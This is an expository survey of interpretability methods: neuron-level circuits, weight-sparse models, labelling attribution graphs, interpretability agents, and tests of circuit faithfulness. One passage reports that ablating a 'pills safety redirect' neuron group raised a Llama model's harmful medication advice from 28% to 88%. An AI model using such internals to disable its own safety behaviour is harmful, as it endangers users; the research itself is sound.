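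Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one possible explanation, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. A neuron can also be polysemantic in a model with no more features than neurons, if the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons. Either way, a feature would involve many neurons, which is why Dunefsky and colleagues turned to transcoders.

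Learned features have drawbacks besides the computing power needed to train them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Error nodes restore the original predictions, but they hide part of the computation.

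A substitute can also match a layer's output but compute it differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of a transcoder and of the original MLP respond to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two responses was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoder features that closely match a single neuron reached 0.3 alone, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

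### Neuron circuits in Llama

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons wrongly treated the entries of an MLP's output as its neurons. The output is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. One active neuron can therefore change every entry, so even a simple computation looks spread out. Using the activations instead made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

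Arora and colleagues scored each neuron with RelP, which gave smaller circuits than integrated gradients. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating only those neurons removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The neuron circuits did about as well as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, even though the feature circuits could include error nodes.

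The connections were less sparse. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to keep more than 80% of the behaviour, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The trace found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had found the same groups with cross-layer features in a different model. To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other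 states. For most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

These tests show that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but the circuit is far from fully explained. The researchers labelled fewer than a tenth of its neurons, and they knew in advance which groups to look for. Some labels are also imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un".

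### How many jobs does a neuron have?

In Llama, Qwen and many other recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The sign determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. Researchers therefore often treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, which Cammarata calls "poles".

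Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most apparent polysemanticity has ordinary causes and that superposition is the wrong explanation. The main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with standard improvements to its architecture, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret.

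For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. These numbers depend on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak and on what counts as one job. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which one auditor might count as a single job that grew and another as two. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90% a rough guide.

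Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more specific tests on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which components caused them and which used the result. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the others.

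They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Using these predictions in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

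The result on weak activations may depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons per token than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but a larger number (about 286,000 compared with 14,000), so a person would have more neurons to examine. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active expert out of the ablation. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

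testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This matters for safety work, which often concerns unusual inputs.

### Judging neurons by what they add

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still do the same thing each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron adds "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

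Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This result concerns what a neuron contributes at a given moment, so it is narrower than a claim that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a circuit for recalling a fact could be large and still readable.

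Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did.

These results leave open whether superposition occurs elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models use something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition in both places would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons are sensible nodes, but interference would still affect the virtual weights between them.

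### What learned features still add

Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons, keeping only those with activations above a threshold. They found that transcoders were better at both reconstructing the MLP's output and preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result in Gemma 3 4B. But when they trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, though they still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no effect on the model's behaviour. However, the correction has to be trained, which removes part of the advantage of using neurons. Arora and colleagues object to selecting neurons by activation, which they consider a poor guide to a neuron's importance for a particular answer.

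Features are clearly better for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never was. Neurons did better in a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, but still matched only 20.1% of the phrases. A neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a feature's, but features stay interpretable at weaker activations, where neurons are more mixed. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons that each have other functions, and transcoder features combine such neurons into a cleaner representation of "red".

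Cross-layer features also shorten paths, whereas a graph of neurons has to include every step. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the cross-layer links don't reflect the model's own computation. In two small cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on these links were the least similar to any neuron. But a feature that correctly summarised neurons from several layers wouldn't resemble any one of them either.

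### Training a model with mostly zero weights

A third option is to train a new model whose circuits are small from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model has little room to spread a concept over many neurons.

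Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when every node outside it was fixed at its average activation. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The nodes are also very fine-grained, since each edge is a single non-zero weight.

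One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In an early MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last token, and the model predicts the matching one.

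Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. This explanation therefore predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it does. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake.

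Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Wider models improve both, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. On more complex tasks, some nodes still serve several functions. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

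They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal from double to single and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. To reduce the compute needed for larger models, they suggest training the sparse partner only on a narrow set of prompts, such as those involving deception or refusal.

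## How is a traced graph turned into a readable schematic?

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. An edge's weight gives the size and sign of an effect, such as one feature adding 3.0 to another's input, but this explains little until a researcher knows what both features represent. The last step of tracing is therefore to work out what the important nodes do, merge those with similar roles, and draw a diagram with a few labelled boxes. Doing this by hand takes one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

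### Working out what a node does

To label a node, researchers usually start with the texts on which it is most active. If a feature responds to "Texas" and the names of Texan towns, "Texas" is a reasonable label. Many features in late layers are easier to label by the tokens they promote, so a feature that raises the logit of "Austin" is labelled "say Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, and Ameisen and colleagues also look at what such a feature connects to in the graph. For an attention head, the attention pattern shows which tokens it takes information from.

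Altered prompts help when a feature's activity on one prompt has several possible interpretations. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give an example from Gemma-2-2B. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature in layer 20 was active on "is", so it could detect that word. On related prompts it was also active on "as" and "the". Its strongest activation, more than twice any other, was on the second "the" in "the state is the capital city", just before "capital", and they labelled it "say capital".

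For a narrow task, researchers can test features on every input. Ameisen and colleagues plotted features' activations across all two-digit additions and found a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Researchers would be unlikely to reach such a precise label from a list of example texts.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that the usual evidence, top texts and promoted tokens, can also miss a node's causes and effects. It describes what happens near the token where the node is active, but the causes and effects may be far away. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preceding eight tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Arora and colleagues therefore use gradients to trace each neuron's activation back to all the tokens of the prompt, and its effect forward to the output logits.

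### The IOI circuit in words

The classic schematic is the one Wang and colleagues drew for indirect object identification (IOI). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name "John" occurs twice, and "went" follows its first occurrence. Seven types of head work on this prompt:

| Type of head | Active at | Attends to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | "John" came just before |
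| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | This name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | The same, found by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal that turns name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | The opposite, which lowers the logit of "Mary" |
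| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | "Mary", if the name movers are ablated |

The early heads detect that "John" has occurred before and record where. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the prompt, and the name movers then copy the other name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the negative heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

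Calling a head a "name mover" implies that it attends to the right name and copies whatever it attends to. The three name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% when the sign of their output was reversed.

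The S-inhibition heads were harder to label because their signal could mean either "avoid the word 'John'" or "avoid the position where 'John' first appeared". Wang and colleagues built prompts in which the two signals conflicted, and found that both mattered, but position mattered more. They then patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from prompts in which the position was different. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Changing the name but keeping the position caused less than 8% of that drop. These early heads therefore mainly pass on the name's position, which an edge score alone couldn't have shown.

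Other parts of the schematic have less support. Wang and colleagues checked that the duplicate-token heads attend to repeated tokens in random text, but they didn't check that the heads' weights copy positions. They also didn't find out how induction heads, which usually help predict the next token, produce a position signal here. The schematic leaves out the MLPs, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

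If GPT-2 small uses this algorithm and finds the answer by rejecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one the model has to complete. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

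### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A person can label 26 heads one at a time, but a graph of features usually has too many nodes for that. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, show how grouping the nodes helps. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

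The researchers labelled the features in the attribution graph and merged those with related meanings into supernodes. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and "capital" leads to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". A direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" forms a shortcut alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

To test the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so the results couldn't influence those choices. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas".

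To swap the state, they then identified a group of California features using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model can use its representation of the state to find the capital. The swap doesn't measure how much the memorised link normally contributes, because they chose how strongly to activate the California features. When they swapped in places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

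Changes in the model's answers are better evidence than changes in other supernodes, because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Its effects on features before that layer therefore match the graph's direct edges by construction.

### What a tidy diagram hides

Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Much of the subjectivity comes from choosing how to group features. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or connections, but neither method produced all the groups they needed.

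A supernode can also contain features that mainly represent something other than its label. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The label is reasonable for this feature on this prompt but would be misleading on most others.

Merging features can hide their opposing effects. If three features in a group contribute +3, +2 and −4 to the next box, the diagram shows a weak arrow of +1. Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by grouping features whose effects have the same sign.

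Diagrams also omit error nodes, which nobody can interpret, and the many weak paths that remain after pruning. Birardi and Paulo report that a human-made diagram of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, with 21 features in five supernodes, has a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of only 0.30. The two-step explanation may still be right, but most of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through something the diagram doesn't show.

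### Letting a language model do the grouping

Patel and colleagues tried perhaps the simplest way to automate this work. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sort the descriptions into named groups. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40–80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

The automatic supernodes were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. A judge model saw the description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the supernode. It was right 66.6% of the time for the human supernodes and 80.8% for automatic ones of similar size. When it had to pick out example texts instead, it scored about 82% on both. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one.

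These tests show whether the members of a group belong together, but a coherent group may explain nothing. On about 200 addition prompts, the pipeline produced 1,885 supernodes, but only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most named a digit or some other piece of the prompt, yet the judge picked the right feature 87% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled such features from plots of many sums, which the pipeline doesn't use.

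The automated pipeline still relies on human judgement, much of which Patel and colleagues wrote into its instructions. For example, they tell GPT-5 mini to leave most grammatical features ungrouped and to keep features for rival answers. The pipeline also ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position.

The low cost makes it possible to search for interesting graphs without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia sentences, had another model shortlist ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that the model was already planning to name a river when it wrote "Fork".

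### Grouping by cause and effect

ADAG groups neurons using the information about causes and effects that Patel and colleagues leave out. It puts neurons together if they respond to the same prompt tokens and push the same logits in the same direction. It scores each pair by the harmonic mean of these two similarities, so a pair scores high only if it matches on both. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

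A language model then describes each group, and a second model uses the description to predict which tokens activate the group and which logits it changes. Each description is scored by the correlation between these predictions and the true values. Arora and colleagues compared the language model's descriptions with an expert's for eight hand-made groups in Llama 3.1 8B's version of the Dallas circuit. The two sets scored about the same on inputs (0.77 and 0.78), and the language model's scored higher on outputs (0.81 compared with 0.65). However, the language model had 20 attempts at each description, and only the best one counted.

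Ablating the groups that ADAG found gave mixed results. Ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect when ablated on their own.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes makes Llama recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Ablating a group called "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, which fits its name. Ablating another group, "urgent medication reminders", reduced the rate to zero. But they think this group handles instruction-following in general, so even a group with a large effect can have a misleading name.

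### Testing labels by swapping answers

Birardi and Paulo label features using fixed rules based on how the features respond to altered prompts. If a feature is most active on the same content word in at least 80% of the prompts, that word becomes its label. If it is consistently most active on words like "is" or "the", and is in layer 7 or later, its label is "say" plus a nearby content word. Anyone can check why a feature received its label, but they didn't test how much the results depend on the thresholds.

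They tested the labels with swaps like the one from Texas to California. Starting from each of the 49 other states, they tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with automatic groups and for 38 when a person grouped the Dallas features. Random features never worked. The features for the other state always came from the automatic method, so the test compares human and automatic grouping on only one side of the swap.

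Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen by influence alone. The 72.8% is generous, because a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers tried other strengths when the default failed. About 31% succeeded with all the groups and the default strength.

The method did about as well on book authors (77.8%) but worse on company founders (41.7%) and painters' first names (18.9%). In one failure, Birardi and Paulo amplified "company" features for Oculus to make the model name its founder, but the model continued with "Rift", the company's headset. The features apparently represented the product, so the label was wrong.

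### Agents that run their own experiments

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, let a language model choose the experiments. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, examined one head or MLP at a time. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts, and it made about 14 such requests per component. A separate step grouped the components by function. On six published circuits, including IOI and Greater-Than, the agent's labels often matched the researchers', though usually not perfectly. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results did about as well.

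Agreement with published labels is a doubtful measure, though, because the labels may be wrong. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in 150 samples of ordinary text the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The agent may also have memorised the published labels. When Haklay and colleagues simply asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads by number and gave their roles. But memory can't explain all of the agent's success, because its accuracy fell sharply when they heavily scrambled the experimental results.

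Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of this swap for every pair of heads in a circuit, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1. A positive score means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28.

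The published groups scored higher than the agent's average on all five tasks tested this way, but the agent's results varied widely between runs. On a task about completing acronyms, the agent averaged −0.02 and its best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published groups. Someone using such an agent could run it several times and keep the highest-scoring grouping.

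## How is a circuit checked against the model's behaviour?

A labelled diagram of a circuit makes four separate claims about the model, and each has its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour (faithfulness) | Ablate everything else. The behaviour should stay. |
| Nothing relevant is missing (completeness) | Ablate the circuit. The behaviour should disappear. |
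| Nothing in the circuit is idle (minimality) | Remove one part. The behaviour should change. |
| The parts do what their labels say | Swap in a part's output from another prompt for which the label is equally true. The behaviour should stay. |

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out components that matter. Suppose a researcher finds the name movers in GPT-2 small but misses the backup name movers. The circuit is faithful because the backups do little while the name movers work. But if the name movers are ablated, the circuit loses its preference for "Mary", whereas the full model's logit difference falls by only 5%.

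Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to find such disagreements. They remove the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, then compare the logit differences F:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If a circuit is complete, it should perform about as well as the full model when the same set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. This should hold for every set, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them, so researchers can only search for sets that produce a large difference. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit did much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

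A simpler test ablates the whole circuit at once. Arora and colleagues calculate

completeness = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(M) − m(nothing))

where m(rest) is the metric with the circuit ablated and m(nothing) is the metric with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4, ablating everything gives 0, and ablating the circuit leaves 1, then completeness is 0.25. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfect circuit scores 0. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses a similar measure called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit has as much effect as removing every candidate component.

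If the rest of the model no longer reproduces the behaviour after a circuit is removed, that is weak evidence for the circuit. In *Query Circuits*, this happened with circuits found by every method tested, so the test didn't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

Ablating a component and patching it can also give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model. Suppose a model answers "no" when a sum is negative, and two components each contribute −0.5 to the sum on one prompt and +1 on another. Patching one component's value from the second prompt into the first raises the sum from −1 to +0.5 and flips the answer. Setting that component to zero instead raises the sum only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

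Redundancy also makes it harder to test whether a circuit is minimal, because removing one of two interchangeable heads changes nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore count a head as necessary if removing it substantially changes the circuit's performance when some other set of heads has already been removed.

Some behaviours may not have a small circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model learns labels from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label, while a random set of about the same size did no better than keeping no heads. A circuit of 189 heads had a larger margin than the intact model, but it is not very sparse.

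### How the score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier studies and shows that no two used the same test. It then retests several published circuits. Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of every head outside the IOI circuit with its average over prompts that each contain three different names, and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The table shows how this score changes with the test.

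| Change to the test | IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use values from a corrupted prompt instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

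Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues think Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in the circuit if they had seen such results, and might have chosen different edges.

Averaging the logit differences before computing a percentage can give a very different result from averaging each prompt's percentage, because some prompts have small logit differences. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But the percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands. The circuit matches the model on average partly because errors in opposite directions cancel.

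A circuit defined by its edges should be tested by ablating edges, since ablating only whole heads leaves some connections outside the circuit intact. The right replacement value depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if it should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages if it should only explain which name the model outputs.

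In another task, Pythia-2.8B names an athlete's sport from three options. Replacing everything with averages lowers accuracy to chance, about 33%. Replacing everything with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport lowers it to 0%, because those values lead the model to the wrong sport.

The choice of replacement activations also explains why ACDC had recovered the tracr circuits only when it used zeros. In the model that computes the proportion of x's, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Zeros destroy that information, so the circuit needs the edge, but the edge can be left out when the replacements come from a corrupted prompt, which has the same positions. When Miller and colleagues removed such edges from the reference circuits, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly using corrupted prompts.

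### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing what a random circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
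- *Independence:* with the circuit ablated, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- *Minimality:* removing an edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To create useless edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| tracr: proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
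| tracr: reverse a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest passes. A circuit passes the independence test whenever the test detects no relationship, even if one exists.

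The IOI and Greater-Than circuits contain unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the Greater-Than circuit without making either circuit less faithful. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their performance isn't due to chance.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside it. It did for all four circuits found in trained models. But for IOI and Greater-Than, corrupting the circuit changed the score more than corrupting the entire model did. This is possible because corrupting only part of a model can push the logit difference below its value on an ordinary corrupted prompt. The effect disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead, and they conclude that this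 kind of test is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Prompts on which a circuit fails

These tests mostly measure average performance. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases. For each of three tasks, they paired every one of 1,000 clean prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts and calculated the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions for all million pairs.

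| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 14.64 would mean the circuit gave that token a probability of about 1 in 2.3 million. The worst IOI prompts often involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The dataset has only eight objects, so other objects might cause worse failures.

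On the Docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt. The circuit tended to predict "file", a parameter name that appeared in that prompt but not in the clean one. By contrast, the Greater-Than circuit's top prediction matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

This test is harsher than the one the circuits were built to pass, because the original IOI pairs differed only in the names, whereas these could also differ in the object and the place. The KL divergence can also be large even when the circuit predicts the right name.

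### Testing the labels with causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass all these tests even if its labels are wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test the labels too. If a label describes everything that matters about a component's output, the component's outputs on any two prompts with the same value for that label should be interchangeable.

Suppose a model receives three numbers, and a researcher thinks component A checks whether the first is above 3. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the researcher can run the model on the first input but replace A's activation with the one from the second. If the researcher is right about A, the model's behaviour shouldn't change.

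Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, all in the same run:

1. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
2. For each input to a component that the explanation calls important, pick a random prompt with the same label value. Apply the procedure to that input too, using the new prompt.
3. Take the inputs that the explanation calls unimportant from a random prompt.
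4. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

Redwood Research tested causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and the combined explanation recovered 72%. More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they allow more activations to be replaced. The 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because 0% is defined as the loss with randomly shuffled labels, which is very high for such a confident model. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, which is worse than the loss of about 0.57 from giving every input the same probability of being balanced.

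*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. Testing its claims about the query, value and key separately recovered 51%, 90% and 79% of the heads' effect on the loss, but testing all three together recovered only 35%.

The researchers then revised the explanation to let the head match the last three tokens instead of one. This and some other changes raised the score to 76%. They also noticed that three heads in the first layer attend to earlier copies of the current token. Adding a simplified description of those heads raised the score to 86%.

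Variengien, who had worked on the original IOI study, later applied causal scrubbing to its circuit. With the MLPs computing as usual, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference. When the explanation also restricted which connections could pass through MLPs, it kept 22%. Both results varied widely between prompts. Variengien says they are so far below the original 87% because values from random prompts do more damage than averages, and because causal scrubbing tests individual paths instead of whole heads. Variengien still thought the circuit was probably among the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but concluded that many other paths matter too.

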